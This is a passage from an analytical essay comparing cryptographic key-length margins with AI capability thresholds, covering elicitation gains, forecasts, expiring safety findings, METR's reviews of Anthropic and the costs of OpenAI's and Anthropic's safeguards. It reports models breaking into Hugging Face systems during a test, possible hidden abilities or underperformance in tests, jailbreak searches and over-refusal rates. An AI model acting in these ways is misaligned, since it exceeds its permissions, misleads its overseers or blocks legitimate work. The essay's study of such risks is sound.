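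Wei and colleagues gave attackers a fixed budget instead of a fixed method. They allowed eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor to improve a freely available model with 32 billion weights, without help from people or stronger models. The model's success on cyber puzzles from a competition for high-school students rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The test had only 36 puzzles, which were easy by professional standards, and a real attacker could spend far more on computing.

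Wei and colleagues also compared their method with seven earlier assessments, including ones by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK and US governments. None covered more than two of the five kinds of modification they considered. Most published scores from that period therefore left out several ways an attacker could improve the same model.

### Separating elicitation from new models and lower prices

An unchanged model can improve only through elicitation, but many published trends do not measure those gains. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Each point on that trend is a new model, so a company that used this rate as its allowance for an old model would greatly overestimate how fast that model improves.

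AISI's biology results also compare successive models, so they don't measure how much any one model gained after its first test. On open-ended questions, models scored below experts with PhDs in 2022 and up to 60% above them by 2025.

Sometimes a developer changes a model without changing its name. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later a newer one. The newer version was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a computer network, and did so in three of ten attempts. This was not an elicitation gain, because the weights had changed, but it does mean that a safety judgement has to specify the exact model version it covers.

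Comparisons between models can also hide differences in elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that if two teams test two models, each with its own best scaffold, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. The study therefore ran five models in the same three scaffolds.

AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep its trend comparable over time. With a limit of 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

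Falling prices are a separate factor. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. Someone with a copy of an old model would get only part of that reduction, because some of it comes from newer models that need less computation for the same result. But cheaper hardware would still let that person run the old model for longer.

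AISI's data suggest a way to estimate how fast scores rise as prices fall. In its cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the price of running this model halved every year (an invented rate), an attacker with a fixed budget would gain about 5.4 points a year without any new technique. If a tester had already used a larger budget than attackers could afford, the score would already include some years of those gains.

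### Attempts to forecast the gains

Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the work of Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time for stolen or openly released models. They arrived at "very rough estimates" and concluded that the data were insufficient. They needed experiments showing how well different techniques combine, and tests closer to dangerous abilities.

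In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published two numerical forecasts for January 2026, one for models in their simple scaffold and one for the best publicly known agents.

| Test | Simple scaffold | Best agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 33 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 11 points |

The difference is in effect a forecast of the elicitation gain, although each figure is for the best model expected by then, not an existing one. The forecast gap of 33 points on software was slightly wider than the 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's tests up to October 2025 showed the gap starting to close, which suggests that the forecast was too high.

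The cybersecurity forecast may have been too low. Pimpale and colleagues attributed the small gap to how little people had worked on eliciting Cybench performance. They also warned that their method ignored the growing use of test-time computation, from which AISI found large gains on its own cyber tasks a year later. A trend in elicitation gains partly reflects how hard people have tried so far, so it can jump when more people start trying.

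The method was also imprecise. When Pimpale and colleagues applied it to past results on six other tests, its typical error for leading models was about 10 percentage points, nearly as large as the forecast gap on Cybench.

In 2024, METR wrote that agents generally did not make good use of much more computation, and its results with GPT-4 supported this. By late 2025, new models could make use of computation budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. METR may have been right about GPT-4, but anyone who applied its finding to later models would have set their margins too low. Lenstra and Verheul could use a single rate for RSA because every attacker was trying to factor the same kind of number, but the rate for AI may have to be measured again for each generation of models.

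AISI is now trying to use cheaper runs to predict what a model would achieve on a large budget. If this works, testers could estimate part of the gain before anyone spends the money. It is hard to know where the improvement stops. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they studied on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so those results do not show the level at which success would flatten out.

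Such predictions would still cover only techniques that testers already know. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, and calls the right amount of elicitation an open question. Measuring how quickly new techniques add to an old model's abilities would require retesting the same unchanged model every few months with the best methods then available, which none of these studies did.

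## Which parts of a key-length table can be applied to capability thresholds

Cryptographers were measuring security strength in bits before they began forecasting how many bits they would need. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, whatever the cipher or the year, so Lenstra and Verheul could add the bits needed to offset cheaper computers to the bits needed to offset richer attackers. AI developers would need a similar unit to build up a margin below a capability threshold in the same way.

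### A unit for dangerous ability

Test scores don't add up like bits in a key. For example, a test of a harmless skill, such as rebuilding a car engine, might have ten questions on each of ten steps. If one model answers every question correctly on seven steps and none on the other three, and a second model answers seven of the ten questions correctly on every step, both score 70%.

A beginner who relies on the first model for all ten steps will never finish the engine. With the second model, the beginner will finish it about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). But a mechanic who already knows the three missing steps will always succeed with the first model, and only about 8% of the time with the second. Which model is more useful depends on who is using it, and the score doesn't show that. Effective compute has a similar weakness, because two developers who used the same amount may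 have trained their models on very different amounts of biology data.

The nearest published proposal is a shared list of warning signs. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, recommends that standards bodies such as NIST agree on a set of "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability. For example, finding a flaw in a program is one component of carrying out a cyberattack. The list would replace companies' own thresholds, which critics consider too loose. Pistillo cites the complaint that reasonable people could disagree about what OpenAI's 2023 framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical or biological weapons. A draft of the EU code asked companies, where possible, to define their risk tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale", but the final code lets each company choose its unit.

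With such a list, outsiders could compare two companies' models, but they still couldn't measure how far either model is from being dangerous. If a model has four of six components, the last two might be a week away or five years away. NIST's broad categories for post-quantum algorithms partly answer this objection, since they show that a standard can work with a coarse scale. But cryptographers can estimate how much computation each category stands for, while nobody can say how much work separates a model from the components it lacks.

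METR's time horizon looks more like a real unit, because progress from one-hour to two-hour to four-hour tasks counts as two doublings. But one of its main developers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. The note also corrects the common misreading that a model with a four-hour horizon can work alone for four hours.

Tests can also saturate, meaning that models score too close to the top for the results to distinguish between them. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. A cryptographer can always make a problem harder by adding bits, but a tester has to invent harder tasks and then measure how people perform on them.

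### Rates that work for months but not for decades

Lenstra and Verheul based their growth rate for factoring on about thirty years of results, and the public factoring record then advanced less than half as fast as they forecast. AI developers have only a few years of measurements, which cover different skills and use different methods.

METR measured about a sixfold rise in time horizons over nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. AISI estimated a doubling every 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Both may be right, since the tasks differ. The choice of rate makes little difference to a three-month forecast, because horizons grow 1.8-fold at METR's rate and 1.6-fold at AISI's. Over two years, they grow about 119-fold at METR's rate and 34-fold at AISI's. A growth rate from AI tests could therefore help set an alert threshold for the next round of testing, as in Google DeepMind's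 approach, but it would be nearly useless for a table that runs to 2050.

Both rates also compare new models with older ones. For a model that doesn't change, METR's experiment with GPT-4 implied a gain of about 8 points a year from better elicitation, with a plausible range from zero to 16. A developer who assumed 8 could be off by as much as 8 points a year in either direction.

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) recommends that companies forecast future abilities as well as test present ones. The paper, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares Anthropic's first policy with guidance from the UK government. It describes forecasts as essential for acting in time but "presently quite difficult", and tests of present abilities as a stop-gap.

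Even a forecast based on a well-measured rate of improvement fails if capabilities jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". This weakens Anthropic's 2024 argument that the missing sixfold buffer posed little risk because its models had improved fairly smoothly.

Lenstra and Verheul forecast only steady progress and covered sudden breakthroughs in a disclaimer. An AI company could do the same. If it published its assumed rate of progress as a number, others could later check that rate against what happened, as people have done with factoring.

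### How long "below threshold" has to hold

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, a finding that it is below a threshold needs to hold until the next test and then for as long as it takes to put stronger protection in place, a period that Mosca's inequality also includes. A developer that tests every six months and needs four months to build safeguards must look ten months ahead. A rough growth rate is of some use over a period that short.

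Stolen or released weights are harder to deal with. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend closer monitoring after release, for example by round-the-clock security teams. That helps with a model the developer still runs, but not with a copy on a thief's computer.

The protection period for such a copy has no obvious end, so even slow growth could eventually use up any margin. For example, if a stolen model scores 40 on a test with a threshold of 90 and gains 8 points a year, it would reach the threshold in a little over six years.

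One reply is that an old model matters less each year because the same attacker can use newer ones. This may well be true of a model that is already far behind, but as a general rule it makes the threshold depend on how dangerous everything else has become. Anderson-Samways and colleagues criticise thresholds of this kind, including Anthropic's early idea of placing its Level 4 where AI becomes the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. If the risk of a biological attack without AI rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before the stronger safeguards applied.

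Cryptographers protect data for very long periods by choosing keys so long that the growth rate hardly matters, such as the 256 bits ECRYPT recommends for data that must stay secret for 30 to 50 years. A company that wants to publish a model's weights could similarly choose a model far below the threshold. For a model it doesn't intend to publish, good security shortens the period, because the finding that the model is below the threshold only has to hold until the next test as long as nobody else has a copy.

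### Two orders of magnitude

Anderson-Samways and colleagues also suggested a numerical gap between successive thresholds. They would define each threshold by how much AI without safeguards raises the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They based the numbers on a survey of the limits that regulators in various countries had set for accidents of that size in other industries.

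The maximum tolerated risk in the survey ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Britain's safety regulator set the loosest limit in 1991 and later tightened it tenfold. The Czech Republic used the strictest for hazardous facilities. Regulators often also set a "broadly acceptable" level, generally a hundredth of the maximum.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues copied this arrangement. A company would place the threshold for Level 4 within the range of maximum risks and the threshold for Level 3 a hundred times lower. If it chose one event in 10,000 years for Level 4, Level 3 would begin at one event in a million years. They called the suggestion very tentative and wanted a government body or an industry group to set the final figures.

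A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 bits. At the rate Lenstra and Verheul assumed, computing power would take ten years to close it. If the risk from AI rose in proportion to effective compute, and effective compute grew ninefold a year as in Anthropic's example, the gap would last about two years. Nobody knows whether risk rises that way. The hundredfold figure comes from the customs of other industries, and no record of errors in AI forecasts supports it.

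The main objection is that a company can't measure probabilities this low, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues partly concede. The Level 3 threshold in the example, one event in a million years, is a probability of 0.0001% a year. METR's bound for releasing a model with a horizon under one hour is 0.1%, a thousand times higher, although it is per release rather than per year. A company might thus be unable to show that even a weak model was below Level 3. Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggest using thresholds described in words alongside the numbers, which helps with this problem but gives up some of the precision they wanted.

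The starting limit, set for Level 4, also matters more than the hundredfold gap. The loosest and strictest limits in the survey differ by a factor of a million, so a company could far more than offset the gap by choosing a looser starting limit.

Even so, the proposal improves on "headroom" and "sufficiently far" because it commits a company to figures that others can dispute, as Silverman disputed the 1982 date for DES. It also exposed a problem with Anthropic's tentative Level 4. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people without AI is above 1% a year. A threshold equal to that risk would be a hundred times higher than the loosest limit in the survey.

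Any reserve would also have to allow for models that underperform when tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

### Setting a fivefold gain against the sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer and called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. In the worst case, just before the next test, this left a margin of 6/4 = 1.5 times. That margin had to cover everything else, including mistakes in the tests and any better elicitation developed after them.

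Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain is 3.3 times the remaining buffer.

Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and that the tests can detect the first warning signs at 100.

1. Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test is due at 396.
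2. Soon afterwards, somebody discovers a technique worth a fivefold gain. If the model stays at 99 units, it now performs like one trained with 495, which is still below 600. The full buffer is enough for a model that doesn't change.
3. If training continues, the model becomes dangerous at 120 units, because 120 × 5 = 600. At ninefold growth a year, that takes about a month.

Anthropic also tested every three months, partly to catch gains of this kind. In this example, the next test could come two months after the model became dangerous, and it would help only if the testers had heard of the new technique.

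The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the buffer was a distance to dangerous abilities, while Davidson and colleagues mostly measured gains on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The same technique might improve performance on a dangerous task by much more or much less. Their estimates also describe models from 2023 and earlier.

Anthropic's testers were also supposed to use any known technique that cost less than 1% as much as training. Most of the techniques in the study were below that limit, so a careful test at 99 units would already have included their gains. The example therefore applies only to techniques that appear after the test or that the testers missed, as Anthropic's testers did in some early tests.

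There was also no way to tell where 100 and 600 units fell on the compute scale. The example can't show that any real model came close to a threshold, but it suggests that the effect of one overlooked technique could have been larger than the allowance for everything else.

### Findings that expire

NIST's retirement dates take effect unless NIST decides to move them. From 2014, agencies could no longer sign with 1024-bit RSA keys, although nobody had publicly factored one. The AI counterpart would be a "below threshold" finding that expires on a set date. The developer would then have to treat the model as having reached the threshold until new tests showed otherwise.

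Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to setting an expiry date. It had a six-month trigger for new assessments and counted an inconclusive assessment as a crossed threshold. It would have set an expiry date if it had also counted an overdue assessment as inconclusive. The current policy has neither the six-month trigger nor the rule on inconclusive assessments.

Anthropic now replaces its findings instead of letting them lapse. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes an example. In February, Anthropic estimated a "very low" risk that its models would tamper with the systems or decisions of the organisations using them. In August, it raised this to "low" because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The February estimate remained Anthropic's published view until the new report came out.

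The EU code's requirement to update a report when its justification weakens is closer to an expiry date, but somebody has to notice the weakness first. A retirement date takes effect even if nobody has noticed a weakness, which is useful if attackers keep their best methods secret.

Other published findings have a different kind of limit. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions leading to catastrophe. Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. This limit stops a company from applying an old finding to a very different new model, but better elicitation would not necessarily invalidate the finding for the same model.

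METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Someone reading it in December can see from the title that the evidence is nine months old, but has to guess how much of it still applies.

Pistillo proposes that a company make a safety case at several milestones in a model's development and use, then revise its policy based on what it learned. This would address a criticism Pistillo reports, that the policies lack clear mechanisms for regular updates. A milestone is a better trigger than a date if the risk comes from something the company does, such as giving the model new tools, but a date is better if the risk comes from other people's discoveries, because those don't follow the company's schedule.

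An expiry date is useful because it makes somebody justify keeping an old finding, which would otherwise stand until somebody made the case against it. The date is arbitrary, since no model becomes dangerous overnight, but NIST's dates are equally arbitrary, and NIST has postponed several of them.

A more serious objection is that a company may renew its finding and repeat the old mistake. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and retroactively raised its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Eleven months is longer than any of Anthropic's reporting intervals. Regular renewal doesn't guarantee that somebody will find such a gap, but it makes this more likely, especially if different people check each time.

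Expiry also does little about released weights, because the copies keep working after the developer declares its finding void.

### Who checks the estimate

Anyone could try to factor the RSA challenge numbers. Eric Lu didn't need the RSA company's permission to factor RSA-260, and anyone who doubted the result could check it by multiplying the two primes. Outsiders could therefore discover that factoring had progressed more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul forecast, without trusting them or the people who set the records.

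Companies run most tests of dangerous abilities in private, for some good reasons. A published set of questions about biological weapons could help people trying to make them, and future models might learn the answers in training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some relevant information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions.

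METR's October 2026 review shows that this can work, at least in part. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

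If risk is judged to be low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, that conclusion becomes weaker with every improvement in the models or in elicitation. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

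Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes after hearing the company's comments, and none altered its conclusions. The review checked Anthropic's reasoning without running new tests of the models, so it is more like a referee's report on a key-length paper than a new factoring record.

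Two of METR's other reviews dealt more directly with a capability threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, and at the time METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. SiliconANGLE reports that in August Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, the point at which the company would start to worry, but that the company was less confident of this than before.

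METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR, which had seen extensive internal data by then, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under UK government guidance, which Pistillo cites, thresholds should be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. Anthropic's early warning threshold apparently doesn't meet that standard.

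Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and listed what it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to see it.

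Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, had made a similar point in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anybody to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra admits that this has limits. For a report on a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, METR described its methods but kept its prompts and code private.

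*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR itself discloses the social ties and the fact that it shares a building with employees of AI laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

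Anthropic has since changed the terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026) reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic gave up its right to block publication, but it can still remove information in a few narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

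The new terms address part of the objection about authority, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and could presumably withdraw them. The terms do little about the social ties. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those inspectors work for a government, and a bank can't remove them.

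## What a margin costs and what happens when it runs out

A longer key takes a little more computing time, and the extra time shrinks as processors improve. An early capability threshold can delay a developer by weeks and deprive its customers of useful work, and the developer may never learn whether the danger was real.

### What longer keys cost

AES encrypts data by scrambling each block in repeated rounds. NIST's standard specifies 10 rounds for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key, so doubling the key length takes only about 40% more computation.

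Longer keys slow RSA much more. The work grows roughly with the square of the key length for encrypting and with the cube for decrypting. Keys meant to last until 2040 are about three times as long as 1024-bit keys, so Lenstra and Verheul estimated that they would be 9 (3²) to 27 (3³) times slower. Moving from 2048 to 3072 bits makes encrypting about 2.3 times slower and decrypting about 3.4 times slower. With ECRYPT's 15,360 bits for very long-lived secrets, decrypting would be 125 times slower than with 3072 bits.

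The move to 3072 bits is usually bearable, because many systems use RSA only to set up a connection and encrypt the data itself with AES. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, cheaper hardware would make up for a 3.4-fold slowdown in less than three years.

### What early thresholds cost

OpenAI tightened its monitoring of advanced models in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. That is half the percentage for AES-256, but encryption is a tiny part of what most computers do, while running models is one of an AI company's main expenses. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also used about 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

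A margin also inconveniences users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Security researchers lose more, because they often have to write a small working attack to prove that a software flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. The safeguards remove nearly all of this ability for defenders outside the programme.

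Delay is the hardest effect of a margin to measure. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. A company that waits may also lose customers to rivals, which doesn't happen when a company lengthens its keys.

### Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards in May 2025

In early 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons not to need stronger safeguards. But the model had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to protect its next top model more strongly, even if it could not yet show that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to have to refine them in use.

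That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tested before. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make such weapons, and these results did not prove that Opus 4 had it. But under Anthropic's policy, failing to show that a model was far enough below the threshold was reason enough to apply Level 3.

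The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted users could get exemptions, and Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights, such as requiring two people to approve access.

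Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests and add "moderate" computing costs. It kept the right to return to Level 2 if Opus 4 turned out not to need the protection. Nine months later, Anthropic reported that it was still improving the safeguards and had introduced them "at reasonable costs". Its biological tests remained inconclusive, so the question that prompted the safeguards was still open.

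### OpenAI's biology decisions in 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejects waiting for a biological incident before deciding how much protection is enough. The company had already put early versions of its safeguards on models below the threshold, such as o3, and used them to fix problems in its review process.

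A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. OpenAI treated it as High, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to the *ChatGPT agent system card*. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the same account to Fortune (2025). In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High on the same basis.

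A High model needs safeguards before release, so ChatGPT agent refused potentially dangerous requests, and automated systems flagged suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI also trained its models not to give the general public detailed laboratory steps, so some honest biologists got less help. OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions fuller access.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the classification as an example for other developers to follow. Later results suggest that OpenAI was early rather than wrong. Astra scored 48.4% in 2026 on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, well above the 80th percentile of experts (36.4%). But a test score doesn't show that a novice with the model's help would succeed in a laboratory.

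### Astra in August and September 2026

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert judgement and a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

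OpenAI had promised since April 2025 that if a model was Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It may have regarded those requirements as the missing specification. Or it may have thought that a suspected Critical model did not require a full halt, although in biology it had treated a model that might be High exactly like one proven to be. OpenAI did not explain its reasoning in the announcement.

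The new requirements included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If the monitoring raises a top-priority alert and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns. The two-week pause followed an incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face systems during a cybersecurity test, so the threshold was not the only cause.

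On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its experts had set the model to work on a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this amounts to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

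Two days later OpenAI released the model, at first to selected organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Daybreak Blue members were to get it later. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users can review an interrupted task and continue it, but a task running through the API stops.

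These limits affected a product in defensive cybersecurity, a field that OpenAI saw as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). That makes the limits a more credible sign of concern, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to loosen them.

The warning came 25 days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and 27 days before the release. The lower threshold had given more notice, since OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, six months earlier. In biology, Astra was still below all four of OpenAI's provisional marks for Critical, nearly 14 months after ChatGPT agent. On one, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. The amount of notice a two-level policy gives therefore varies, because progress between the levels can take half a year in one field and stall in another.

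### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's difficulty measuring biological risk became one of its main arguments for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

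The company could still add safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and a model that may or may not have crossed the threshold is poor evidence that they should.

Anthropic also argued against pausing alone, because it feared that less careful companies would take the lead if its competitors continued. The safeguards for more capable models might have to stop the best state intelligence services from stealing weights. RAND, a research institute, judged that level of security "currently not possible" in a report that Anthropic cites. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

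The new policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it can't keep the risk acceptable. It also moves protection against theft by states to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did not match them. It now promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

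In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

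Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same threshold without equivalent ones. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point", but thought the new transparency commitments still mattered somewhat.

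The critics are more convincing about what outsiders could reasonably have believed. The original policy contained a plain commitment to pause, and staff defended it as one. But Anthropic dropped only some of its commitments when they began to constrain it. It kept the Level 3 safeguards, which had already taken effect, and gave up mainly the more demanding commitments for later models.

One of those was very close, because Anthropic was already struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level research threshold. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain, in an "affirmative case," how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy removed this threshold and kept only the higher one for AI research, though the new Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

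Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund work at GovAI, a research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity. They first reacted rather negatively, mainly because the loss of the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the new public list of safety goals. On balance, they prefer an honest admission to a promise that the company would not have kept. Habryka and Mowshowitz also think Anthropic was right to admit this, but want people to trust it less for having made the promise.

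Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". An early result supports the second worry. Anthropic marked its published goal of launching ambitious security research projects as complete on 2 April, after choosing two projects and starting work on them.

Much of this dispute doesn't arise with key lengths. Someone who chooses a longer key protects their own data even if nobody else does, and NIST's dates apply to all federal agencies at once. A developer that pauses bears all of the losses, while most of the benefit goes to other people and disappears if a competitor builds the same model. This supports Anthropic's argument for common rules. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this argument should campaign harder for regulation.

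OpenAI's slowdown in August is some evidence against the view that no company will hold itself back. But it lasted weeks, and a company can slow down for that long and keep its competitive position. It doesn't show what would happen if the safeguards took a year to build.

### Do wide margins cause too many false alarms?

A wide margin will sometimes trigger safeguards for a model that doesn't need them. If this happens often, staff may start to treat the threshold as a formality, and managers may look for ways around it.

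The public cases don't show a series of false alarms. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra within a month, and nobody has settled whether Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent needed the extra protection. But there are few cases, and companies may not publicise the alarms they decide to ignore. Nobody can calculate how often such alarms are wrong while some cases remain unresolved.

How much an alarm disrupts a company probably matters more than how often it sounds. In an invented example, a company tests ten models a year, and a wide margin sets off alarms for eight of them, only one of which is dangerous. If every alarm delays a release by four weeks, the company loses 32 weeks of release time, 28 of them unnecessarily, and will soon want a narrower margin. If an alarm only switches on filters that already exist, the seven unnecessary alarms do little harm.

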